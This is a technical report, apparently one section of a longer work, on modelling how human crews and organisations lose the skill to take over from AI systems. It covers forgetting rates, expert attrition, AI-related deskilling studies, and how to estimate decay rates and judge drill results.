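Park and colleagues tested a common objection to all these models, that delegation frees people to become better at something else. They used two skills that share a person's time. Moving the saved time to the second skill raised total skill slightly, but only while the AI system was good at the first skill and poor at the second. Once the system was good at both, both of the person's skills collapsed. Even when total skill rises, the gain helps a takeover crew only if the takeover requires the second skill.

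### Using the boundary as a safety condition

A crew's side of the boundary depends only on their current skill and delegation, the AI system's current skill, and the constants D and κ. A verifier with a one-month window can therefore check it without simulating the next ten years, and can reject an action that would put the crew on the wrong side even if performance would rise all month.

In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, a crew never drifts across the boundary by itself. An outside event has to move it across, such as an upgrade of the AI system, an instruction to delegate more, or a newcomer replacing an experienced operator. These are mostly decisions that somebody proposes in advance, so a verifier can check them. Chance can also push a crew across, which is a reason to keep some distance from the boundary.

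The boundary separates states by where the crew will end up if nobody intervenes, whereas the viability kernel described earlier contains the states from which someone can still keep the crew competent. A crew just beyond the boundary can still recover if the plant cuts delegation in time. Forbidding every crossing is therefore stricter than necessary, but it gives an early warning.

The check can be simple. Because the critical delegation never falls as skill rises, a crew is certainly on the safe side if

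- its skill is at least the AI system's, and
- its delegation is below (1 − a)/(1 − a + Da).

This test doesn't require κ. If the engineer knows a and D only as ranges, the highest value of each gives the worst case, since Huang and Vishnoi prove that a larger value of either never raises the boundary. A crew that fails the test may still be safe, so the verifier then has to calculate the whole curve.

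In the upgrade example, the operator with a skill of 0.8 fails because 20% delegation is above the new limit of 11%. The owner could cut delegation to 10% before installing the new system, or make delegation less attractive. Huang and Vishnoi show that adding a penalty λ to each delegated task has the same effect on people's choices as a weaker AI system whose loss is (1 − a)² + λ. With λ = 0.12, people would treat the new system as if its skill were 0.6. This would raise the limit to 25%, and the operator would pass.

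As the AI system approaches perfection, the safe region shrinks to nothing unless delegation has a cost. A cap on delegation still works in that case. If a crew must keep at least a skill of s, and it begins there or higher, it is enough to hold delegation at or below

(1 − s)/(1 − s + Ds).

At that skill level, people learn at least as fast as they forget for any delegation under the cap, so their skill can't fall further. The verifier can treat delegation as nondeterministic between zero and the cap, and nobody has to predict how people will react to the AI system.

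The cap depends heavily on D. To keep a skill of 0.9, the crew may delegate only about 5% of its tasks when D = 2, but 53% when D = 0.1. Skill in this model isn't the same as competence, so the engineer also needs a way to convert a competence floor into a minimum value of s.

Huang and Vishnoi say that their model describes qualitative behaviour and is not calibrated to real people, but they explain how to estimate its values for an individual. The share of tasks delegated gives p, and tests of the AI system on comparable tasks give a. Measuring s requires having the person do randomly chosen tasks without AI, because people who choose their own may keep the easy ones. Repeated measurements then give D and κ. Huang and Vishnoi demonstrated the calculation only on invented data.

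They also list findings that would count against the boundary, including that the estimated side of the boundary fails to predict later skill, or that early reliance makes no difference after controlling for people's initial skill. Until someone runs a study to check, a cap based on a cautious value of D is the safer condition, because it protects the crew whether or not the boundary exists.

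## Modelling what an organisation forgets

An organisation can lose an ability without any of its members forgetting anything. Two waterworks might each have six operators with an average competence of 0.58. At the first, a veteran has a competence of 0.98 and the other five have 0.50 each. At the second, all six have 0.58. Only the first has someone who can teach the others, but a world model that records just the average represents both plants identically.

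Recording each operator's competence separately would help, but the model also needs variables for how many people hold the know-how, whether they can still teach it, and whether the records, tools and suppliers survive. A veteran operator may be a poor teacher, or may retire next month. The manual may describe pumps that the owner has since replaced, and the only firm that makes a vital valve may have closed.

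### How fast wartime shipyards forgot

The best-known estimates of organisational forgetting come from American shipyards in the Second World War. The yards built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, and needed much less labour for each one as they gained experience. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) asked whether that experience lasted. They treated a yard's knowledge as a stock that fades over time and grows with output:

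knowledge this month = r × knowledge last month + ships built this month.

Here r is the share of knowledge that survives a month. If r is 1, the yard forgets nothing, and its knowledge is the number of ships it has ever built. Researchers choose the value of r that best explains the yards' productivity.

In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the blogger kingcnut quotes César Hidalgo's summary of findings by Argote and her colleagues, which puts the loss of knowledge at 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a shipyard that stopped building for a year would keep 3% to 14% of its knowledge. Benkard (2000) applied the same idea to Lockheed's production of the TriStar airliner and found slower forgetting: the firm kept about 61% of its experience after a year.

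Peter Thompson went back to the shipyards' records in the US National Archives. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) showed that estimates of learning changed once he included new data on investment in the yards' equipment. He also found evidence that part of the yards' rise in productivity came from building worse ships. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) controlled for changes in what the yards built and concluded that they forgot much more slowly than earlier researchers had reported, and perhaps not at all.

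Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month and says that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true only at the top of the range. At 3% a month, the yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year and would take almost two years to lose half. Hidalgo also omits Thompson's conclusion that the true rate may be zero.

To see how the estimates can differ so much, suppose a yard slows down for three months and then needs 20% more labour for its next ship. The workers may have forgotten something, but the next ship may also be of a different type that takes longer to build even with no forgetting. A researcher whose equation has no term for the type of ship can attribute the whole 20% to forgetting.

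Economists have had the same argument about aircraft. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes how Nickelsburg and Pilarski analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They had seen assembly lines slow down, and asked whether costs rise because people forget or because of other disruption. *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, which uses data from inside a firm, concludes that other researchers have overstated forgetting and that missing variables can produce large but spurious rates of it.

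Results from other industries vary widely. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss of knowledge in seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* reports that suppliers lose more than 16% a year of the quality gains from experience, and 13% of those from deliberate improvement programmes. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) found much faster forgetting at ambulance companies in Mississippi.

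| Setting | Source | Share left after a year with no new experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wartime shipyards | Argote and colleagues | 3–14% |
| Wartime shipyards | Thompson, as Hidalgo reports him | 48–69%, though he allows for 100% |
| Lockheed airliners | Benkard | 61% |
| Ambulance companies | David and Brachet | 24% |
| Suppliers' quality gains | *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* | 84–87% at most |
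| Architectural engineering | *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* | nearly 100% |

The researchers studied different organisations and measured different things, none of them takeovers, so an engineer can't average these figures into a general rate of forgetting.

The shipyard equation also needs a change before it can describe a plant that an AI system runs. A shipyard gains experience with every ship because its workers build the ships. An automated waterworks can keep supplying water while its operators do none of the work. The equation's last term should therefore count only the cases that people handle themselves. Otherwise the model will overstate the crew's experience by including work that only the AI system did.

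### People who leave and people who forget

Most of these researchers had figures only for whole organisations, so they couldn't tell whether knowledge was lost because people forgot it or because they left. David and Brachet could, because they had records of individual paramedics responding to car crashes, falls, shootings and other injuries. They measured performance by the total time a crew spent outside hospital, treating shorter times as better.

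The companies as a whole carried over about 70% of their experience from one quarter of the year to the next. David and Brachet then separated the paramedics who stayed from those who left. After a quarter, 77% of the experience of those who stayed still counted, compared with 37% for those who left. Skill decay therefore removed 23 percentage points a quarter, and a departure removed another 40. David and Brachet attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover.

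The two causes need different remedies. Refresher training slows skill decay, but it does not stop paramedics from resigning over poor pay or irregular hours.

Other researchers had tried to account for turnover by adding the staff departure rate to their equations. But the turnover rate is the same whether a company loses a veteran or a recruit, and adding hiring and departure rates to the ambulance equations did not change the estimates. The world model should therefore record who leaves, or at least how many of those leaving are experts.

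The ambulance study also found that a paramedic with 50% more experience was only about 40 seconds quicker on a run. If the same relationship holds, losing three quarters of one's experience would add a little over two minutes. An organisation can therefore lose experience rapidly and get only slightly worse at its job. The model needs to include both how fast experience disappears and how strongly competence depends on it.

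The two-to-one ratio between turnover and skill decay probably doesn't apply to a waterworks. Ambulance crews are small, and the nearest available crew has to go, so a company has little chance to match its people to the job. A control room relies more on settled routines than an ambulance crew does. Paramedics also handle emergencies all the time, while a takeover may happen once every two years.

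Knowledge seems to last longer when it is built into equipment. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* found that knowledge embedded in technology faded more slowly than knowledge held in routines or by people. This is a good argument for automation in ordinary operation, but it helps little when people have to take over, because the technology that holds the knowledge may be what has failed.

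### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can store and copy explicit knowledge because they can put it into words or symbols. They have not put tacit knowledge into this form, and perhaps can't, so they have to pass it on by working together.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of the weapons and their designers' recollections. MacKenzie and Spinardi retold part of that history in The Independent. The Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory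 eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stops and no new generation learns from the old one, nuclear weapons will in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them back would have to redo some of the inventing, though they would at least know that a bomb can work.

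In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats this loss as something a disarming state might want. He describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and includes the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling it. The operators of a waterworks want to prevent the loss, but his description is a reminder that an organisation can keep its experts and still lose an ability because something else they need has gone.

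The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes how the scientists who remained tried to train newcomers through simulation to maintain devices they could not test. They also had to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had lain in filing cabinets. Even a decision to use a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could frighten the design teams, because nobody could be sure that the weapon would still work. Without tests, it is hard to find out whether the newcomers had worse judgement than their teachers.

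Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 warhead, gives firmer evidence because the US government tried to recover a lost ability. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible for the warheads no longer knew how to make the material. The agency had kept few records when it produced Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left.

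The agency built a new production facility, but the new Fogbank had faults. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that an original ingredient had contained an essential impurity, which a modern cleaning process removed. The people who made the first batches hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing them before they retired would not have revealed it, although a full chemical analysis of their ingredients might have.

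The engineers eventually succeeded. Fogbank shows that an organisation can recover from losing its experts, but that recovery can take years even with government funding.

### Losing the work that trains newcomers

At the weapons laboratories, a ban on testing took away the cases newcomers used to learn from. Technology can have the same effect. Matthew Beane (2019) studied how trainee surgeons learn, spending two years observing at five sites and interviewing surgeons at other teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs extra hands, so trainees take part from the start and gradually do more of the operation. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console while the trainee watches. Beane found that only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, largely by practising in ways that bypassed the official training.

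The robot in these hospitals made no decisions, so the case is only an analogy for AI. It is still worrying, because nobody had cut the number of trainees. A model that counted trainees would have predicted a steady supply of new surgeons, even though most trainees were not getting the experience they needed.

An AI system at a waterworks could interrupt the path at a different point. New operators usually start with easy alarms, which are also the easiest to automate. If the AI system takes over all of them, people are left with only the hard cases, which beginners can't safely handle.

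### A model that counts experts

A small model with invented numbers can combine these effects. In the model, an expert is someone who can handle a particular takeover and teach others to do it.

Start with departures alone. A waterworks has six experts and trains no replacements. Each expert leaves at a rate of 10% a year, independently of the others, so the chance that a given expert is still there after t years is

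q = exp(−0.1t).

After ten years q is 0.368, so on average 6 × 0.368 ≈ 2.2 experts remain. The chance that none remains is (1 − 0.368)⁶, or about 6%. The chance that exactly one remains is 6 × 0.368 × (1 − 0.368)⁵, or about 22%, so the chance that fewer than two remain is about 29%.

| Years | Average number left | Chance that none is left | Chance of fewer than two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.4% | 4% |
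| 10 | 2.2 | 6% | 29% |
| 15 | 1.3 | 22% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 42% | 81% |

The average number of remaining experts is a poor guide to the danger. The plant should have about two experts left after ten years on average, but there is more than a one in four chance that it will have only one or none.

Having fewer than two experts is serious because training a new one takes time. Suppose it takes three years. If the plant has one expert left and starts training an apprentice today, the expert has a 26% chance of leaving before the training ends. If two experts can share the teaching, the chance that both leave before it ends is about 7%.

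If the six experts leave independently of one another, the chance that all of them leave within the same month is less than one in a trillion. A one-month check therefore has to track how many experts remain, just as it tracks competence.

The assumption that experts leave independently is optimistic. They may all have joined when the plant opened and retire together, or a reorganisation may close their unit. If events that remove all of them at once also occur at a rate of 2% a year, the average number left after ten years falls only from 2.2 to 1.8, but the chance that none remains rises from 6% to 23%.

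Now add training. An apprentice needs three years with a teacher and 30 real cases, and each expert can teach one apprentice at a time. If n is the number of experts and C the number of cases that people handle each year, the plant can produce at most

the smaller of n/3 and C/30

new experts a year. With six experts and 60 cases, both limits are 2. The plant loses only 0.6 experts a year, so it can easily replace them.

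Suppose the owner then installs an AI system that handles 54 of the 60 cases. The experts are still there and willing to teach, but the remaining six cases a year are enough to train only 0.2 experts. The number of experts will fall towards two, where departures also average 0.2 a year. To maintain six experts, people have to handle at least 18 cases a year, so the AI system can take at most 70% of the total. The real limit is probably lower, because experts also need cases to keep up their own skill.

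The model has to track apprentices as well as experts. If the owner stops hiring juniors today, those already in training can keep qualifying for up to three years, so the number of experts may hardly change at first. The number of apprentices and the cases each has completed show the problem much sooner. In the example with the AI system, the apprentices go from sharing five cases a month to one every two months.

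A model can represent each tool or supplier as a variable with two values, available or not. Tools and suppliers may be lost long before the people are. If a vital part comes from a single supplier with a 5% yearly rate of closing, that supplier has a 39% chance of being gone in ten years, compared with 6% for the last expert.

These variables affect takeovers through the individual competences in the model. The expert count changes the highest competence a newcomer can reach through practice. Practice might raise a newcomer's competence to 0.98 with a teacher and enough real cases, but the same hours might never raise it above 0.70 without them.

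### When nobody is left to teach

If n is zero, n/3 is also zero, so the plant can never train another expert and zero experts is an absorbing state. This result depends on the formula's assumption that only existing experts can train new ones. A similar assumption produced near-irreversible loss in one of the models of AI reliance. But people can sometimes work out a lost skill for themselves, as they did with Fogbank.

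A more realistic model allows for reinvention. Suppose a plant with no experts takes ten years on average to produce the first one, with the same chance of success in every month. It then has a 39% chance of producing one within five years but only a 0.8% chance within a month. For a one-month check, zero experts is therefore very close to an absorbing state, and the possibility of reinvention doesn't help a crew that has to take over tomorrow.

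One new expert isn't enough to restore the plant. At best, one expert trains another in three years, and some experts leave in the meantime. At the rates above, the average number of experts would take nearly eight years to grow from one to six, if people were again handling enough cases.

An easier option for a single waterworks is to hire an expert from another one, but this works only while other plants still have experts. If the same AI system runs every waterworks in the country, they may all lose their experts in the same decade, and a model of one plant will be too optimistic if it allows for recruiting from the others. The number of experts in the whole industry may then be a more important state variable than the number at any one plant.

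### What records, retirees and AI tutors can restore

Good records speed up both reinvention and apprentices' learning. David and Brachet argue that failing to record experience makes both kinds of forgetting worse, because existing staff can't refresh their memories and new staff have no body of knowledge to learn from. However, records hold only explicit knowledge, and they become outdated when the equipment changes. A model can reasonably let up-to-date records raise the reinvention rate, but it shouldn't count them as a teacher.

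Retired experts can restore more, because they can watch an apprentice work and correct mistakes that no manual mentions. Their own skill may have faded, but people usually regain a skill faster than they first learned it. If everyone who leaves the waterworks stays able and willing to teach for another five years on average, the chance that no teacher is left after ten years falls from 6% to 0.4%. After twenty years it is still 17%, so the plant has more time to train successors but still needs to train them. The calculation also overestimates how long people who die or leave for a competitor remain available to teach.

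An AI tutor that explains procedures, answers questions at any hour and creates simulated emergencies could remove the model's limit on teachers, but apprentices would still need cases. Suppose people handle six real cases a year and the tutor adds 50 simulated ones. To support six experts, each simulated case would have to be worth about a quarter of a real one. A cautious verifier has to assume that the simulations are worth nothing until someone measures their value.

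The tutor may also share the faults of the system that the crew is supposed to replace. If it learned normal operation from a chlorine sensor that had drifted, it would teach apprentices to trust the wrong reading. While the plant still has an expert, it could check the tutor's lessons against that person's knowledge. It could also have tutor-trained apprentices handle real faults under supervision, and compare them with apprentices who learned from a person. Both checks become much harder once the last expert has gone.

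## Setting the numbers from evidence and checking them

The model's rules for how people and organisations lose abilities need numbers before they can produce predictions. The model requires a starting competence, a decay rate and a recovery rate for each skill, and an estimate of how often people will have to take over.

An engineer can rarely copy these numbers from a published study. Most recent studies of AI and human skill report that people did worse without AI after using it, or worse than people who never had it. People may do worse because they lost a skill, never learned it, made less effort or had different cases to deal with, and only the loss of a skill is evidence about a decay rate.

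### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known study concerns doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The clinics switched the system on or off according to the date, so their doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

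In the three months before the AI system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites this study when it defines deskilling as regression through disuse. But the doctors kept practising. They did 82% as many unaided examinations as before, even though the researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI system arrived. The count covers only diagnostic examinations, so total practice may have fallen further, but doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience would be unlikely to forget so much in three months.

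A change in effort is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They also cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see people from the waiting list. Their diagnostic caseload rose from 795 to 1,382, counting examinations with and without AI. If half the patients had adenomas before and only 39% did afterwards, the detection rate would have fallen from 28.4% to 22.4% without any change in the doctors' performance. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

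With the AI system switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found alone. The AI system may have only partly made up for a loss of skill or effort, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The highest initial rate at any clinic, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points. The five female doctors started at 37.5% and the 14 male doctors at 25.2%, and both groups ended at 22.4%.

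In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors shift their attention when AI takes over part of a task. They may watch each frame less closely and take more care to expose the whole bowel lining. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did stay almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, but these growths are so rare that the data can't rule out a rise or fall of nearly half. Three of the study's researchers replied to the published letters, describing their work as hypothesis-generating and calling for rigorous trials.

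By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy. An engineer modelling these doctors should therefore allow for the possibility that AI causes no loss of skill.

If reduced effort caused the drop, it still matters for safety, because an inattentive crew can also fail a takeover. But effort can fall within weeks and return as soon as someone asks for it, whereas a lost skill returns only with practice. A clinic could find out whether effort or skill has declined by telling its doctors that their unaided detection rate has dropped. If the rate recovers the next day, the model needs a fast-changing variable for attention, and refresher courses would waste money.

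### Students and programmers who learned less

Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. Some students practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and others used a version with safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, that version used input from teachers to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

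When the students later sat an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. The safeguards removed most of this gap.

The 17% is a difference between groups, so it doesn't show that anyone's ability fell. The sessions reviewed material the students had already covered in class, and those with the chatbot most likely learned less from the review because they did less of the work needed to remember it.

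In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn a software library none of them had used, either with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of 0.738 (p = 0.010), and did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

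The reported sizes of the gap are slightly inconsistent. The paper gives it as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4%. The summary from Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it in the text, but its description of a figure puts the score without AI at about 65%.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The unaided programmers had more practice at this, encountering a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. People with at least seven years of programming experience also scored lower with AI. An experienced waterworks crew might therefore learn less about new pumps if an AI system helped them from the first day.

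Quiz scores seem to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed it the coding or debugging averaged 24% to 39%, while those who asked for explanations or concepts averaged 65% to 86%. But each group had only two to seven people, and participants chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't give a monthly decay rate, but it could help set the rate at which newcomers learn. In the earlier example, each day of practice closed 5.4% of a novice's remaining gap, and a novice needed 50 days to reach a competence of 0.95. If AI help cut the learning rate by a quarter, roughly the relative difference between the two quiz scores, the daily figure would be 4.1% and the novice would need 67 days. Nobody has shown that this difference on a programming quiz applies to a control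 room, so an engineer should try a wide range of reductions around a quarter.

A newer working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), is also about students who skip the thinking that leads to learning. It had not been peer-reviewed when FutureEd reported on it.

Tsim and colleagues add the possibility of what they call mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks like real learning. They cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made worse diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and the misled students' confidence no longer matched their accuracy. A model that tracks only how much people have learned would count such a student as competent.

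### How 38% became a decay rate

Park and colleagues needed forgetting rates for their model of human skill and delegation, and calculated them from published results with the formula

rate = −ln(1 − decline)/time.

The decay rate for airline pilots is based on a 38% decline over about 240 months of flying with an autopilot. This gives −ln(1 − 0.38)/240 = 0.478/240, or about 0.002 a month.

The 38% is the share of pilots who failed basic tests of situational awareness, according to a study by Casner and Schooler. To infer a decline from this failure rate, Casner and Schooler assumed that nearly all the pilots would have passed at the start, because the pilots had once mastered the tasks. But nobody had tested the same pilots twenty years earlier.

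The figure may also rest on very few people. Park and colleagues give a range of 38% to 44%, which matches two results from the Boeing 747 experiment described earlier, where six of the 16 pilots made one navigation error and seven made another. If the figure comes from six failures out of 16, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 15% to 65%.

Even if the 38% failure rate were exact, it would not determine the decay rate. The table shows four histories with different decay rates that all end with 62% of pilots passing. The last column applies each rate to a crew that starts at a competence of 0.98.

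| Share who would have passed at the start | When the loss happened | Decay rate a month | Time for a crew to fall to 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Evenly over 240 months | 0.002 | 43 months |
| 80% | Evenly over 240 months | 0.001 | 80 months |
| 62% | There was no loss | 0 | Never |
| 100% | In the first 24 months, then it stopped | 0.020 | 4 months |

The fourth history is quite possible, since a pilot who moves to a modern aircraft may stop navigating by radio beacon and lose most of that skill within two years. In that case, a plant that used the rate of 0.002 would schedule practice more than three years too late.

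Park and colleagues concede that an estimate from a single time point has "zero degrees of freedom". With one measurement and one unknown, there is always a rate that makes the formula fit perfectly, so the fit can't reveal an error. They argue that their comparison is valuable because one model structure works across several fields. But that structure can match any single number, so matching four of them doesn't support it.

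They also applied the formula to the colonoscopy results and obtained a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week. If that continued for a year, the doctors' unaided detection rate would fall from 28.4% to about 10%, but nothing in the study supports such a fall. They obtained a forgetting rate of 0.047 a session from the Turkish students' results, although those students may not have forgotten anything.

### Measuring a decay rate

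A better estimate starts with a test of people's skills before the AI system arrives. The test gives their starting competence, and it is the only measurement that nobody can make later. Veterans and newcomers need separate figures.

The plant then has to test people again after known periods without practice. Two test dates are enough to estimate the rate of forgetting if the engineer already knows the shape of the forgetting curve, but finding the shape takes at least three. It also helps to assign operators at random to practise monthly, quarterly or not at all. If operators choose for themselves, the keen ones will practise more, and the benefit of practice will look larger than it is.

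Recording only whether people pass a test discards much of the information in it. If 98 of 100 operators pass at the start and their skill falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month, Tatel's average for accuracy, about 94 will pass six months later. The margin of error on that change is four or five percentage points, so the plant couldn't be sure that anyone had got worse.

If the plant instead tests the same 100 operators twice, the expected fall in their scores is 0.48 standard deviations. If the correlation between each operator's two scores is 0.7, the margin of error is about 0.15. The monthly loss is then between 0.055 and 0.105 standard deviations.

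The world model should include this whole range, and the verifier then has to allow for the fastest rate. A group that starts with 98% passing would fall to 90% after about seven months at the fastest rate and fourteen at the slowest, so practice is due within seven months. Uncertainty about the rate therefore leads to extra practice, and the plant can compare the cost of that practice with the cost of testing more people to narrow the range.

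A 95% interval can miss the true value, and operators who volunteer for a study may be more skilled than those who don't. The engineer can widen the range to allow for both problems, but should record the reason. Otherwise the next engineer may think the wide range was measured and narrow it without new data.

Each test also gives operators a little practice, so those tested monthly will stay sharper than colleagues who are never tested. The plant can reduce this effect by testing different people at each date, but it then loses the precision of comparing each person with themselves.

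### How often people have to take over

Modellers estimate a takeover rate by counting past takeovers, and a single plant has few of them. Suppose the waterworks had two takeovers in four years. The best estimate is 0.5 a year, but the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 1.8.

This uncertainty affects the choice of a competence floor. In the earlier example, a floor of 0.90 limited the risk of a failed takeover to 22% over five years. Across that interval of takeover rates, the limit could be anywhere from 3% to 60%.

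Pooling the records of similar plants narrows the interval. Forty takeovers at twenty plants over the same four years give a range of 0.36 to 0.68 takeovers per plant per year, and the five-year limit then lies between 16% and 29%. The calculation assumes that takeovers at different plants are independent. If all twenty plants use one AI provider and thirty of the forty takeovers happened during a single outage, the records contain far less information than forty independent takeovers would provide.

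The log should include every time people had to do the task, whatever the reason. Engineers naturally record faults in the AI system, but a provider can also suspend a working service, or a regulator can order a plant to switch the AI off. The level of skill the crew needs depends on whether they get notice of the withdrawal.

The rate also goes out of date when the AI system is upgraded, because the new version may fail less often or in new ways. Until the new version has its own log, the engineer can keep the old upper limit on the rate and add a margin for faults that nobody has seen yet.

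### What a drill can prove

Plant managers can only infer a crew's competence from whether it passes a drill or copes with a real takeover, and a weak crew can pass by luck.

If a crew has competence c, its chance of passing n drills in a row is cⁿ, provided the drills are independent and as hard as real takeovers. After ten passes out of ten, the lower 95% confidence limit on c is the value at which such a run would have a 5% chance, which is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74. Ten perfect drills are therefore not enough to show that a crew is above a floor of 0.90. That takes 29 drills without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.90ⁿ is at most 0.05.

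| Drills | Failures | Competence supported at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 29 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 46 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0 | 0.95 |

A plant that drills a crew once a month needs almost two and a half years to complete 29 drills. By then, the early results describe the crew as it was two years ago. Waiting for 29 real takeovers would be impractical, since at 0.5 a year they would take 58 years.

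The plant could spread the drills over five crews, with six each. Thirty passes would then support an average competence of about 0.90, but they would give much less information about the weakest crew, because a crew with a competence of 0.70 has a 12% chance of passing all six of its drills.

Drill results also go out of date. Suppose a crew passes 29 drills in one intensive week, then does nothing for a month and loses 2.7% of its competence, based on the fastest decay rate in the model. The lower limit falls from 0.90 to 0.88, and the crew no longer meets the floor. It would have needed to pass 39 drills to support 0.90 at the end of the month.

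An engineer can learn more from each drill by combining its result with the model's existing prediction. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to a crew's competence being 0.95 or 0.70. The stronger crew would pass five drills in a row 77% of the time and the weaker one 17% of the time. After five passes, the probability that the crew is the stronger one rises from 50% to 82%. This takes far fewer than 29 drills, but the answer depends on the starting probabilities, which somebody has to justify.

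Graded results also help here, because a crew that corrects a chlorine dose with eight minutes to spare is more reassuring than one that does so with ten seconds left, although both pass. The engineer then needs evidence that the time to spare predicts success in a real takeover.

People's ratings of their own skill are no substitute for testing them. Tsim and colleagues describe a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their own performance.

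### Drills that make a crew look better than it is

Most plants announce their drills, and a crew that knows a fault is coming will look for it. Suppose a crew notices a silent fault with probability 0.80, diagnoses it with probability 0.95 and then handles it with probability 0.98. Its real chance of completing all three steps is the product, about 0.74. In an announced drill the crew is certain to notice the fault, so it passes with probability 0.93 even though noticing is its weakest skill.

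An unannounced drill can measure how well a crew notices problems, but tampering with a working plant is dangerous. The waterworks could instead show the crew a false chlorine reading on their screens while dosing continues to follow the true reading. A supervisor would have to stay in the room and end the drill if a real problem appeared.

Simulators make hard cases safe to practise, but they leave out much of what makes real ones hard, such as noise, fear and constant phone calls. In the retention studies described earlier, people did much worse when the later test differed from their training. The model should therefore treat a simulator's pass rate as evidence about competence and allow for a gap between the two. For example, if crews at a plant passed 95% of simulated takeovers but only 17 of 20 real ones, the gap could be ten points or more, but 20 cases are too few to measure it precisely.

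People also learn the test. If a waterworks uses the same six drill scenarios for practice and assessment, its crews will soon know them by heart. It can guard against this by keeping some faults out of training and using them only for assessment. A crew that passes 98% of the familiar drills and 75% of the new ones has mostly learned the drills, and 75% is the figure to use in the model.

The programming experiment shows how hard it is to stop people from getting help during a test. In their first pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI had used it anyway. Stricter instructions only reduced this to about 25%. In a later pilot, participants scrolled between quiz questions to find clues to the answers. The researchers moved to a different recruitment platform, checked screen recordings and split the quiz into separate pages.

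Those participants received a flat fee regardless of their score. Operators whose jobs depend on a drill have a stronger reason to cheat, and their employer may prefer not to notice, because it would have to pay for practice if they failed. A drill is more convincing if someone outside the plant sets it and confirms that every AI tool in the room is off.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with AI and without it as two separate indicators, and schedule periods of work with the AI system switched off. The same arrangement at a waterworks would give the crew practice and the model regular data. If the plant reported a single combined figure, good results from the AI system could conceal a crew that was getting worse.

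### Checking predictions against new data

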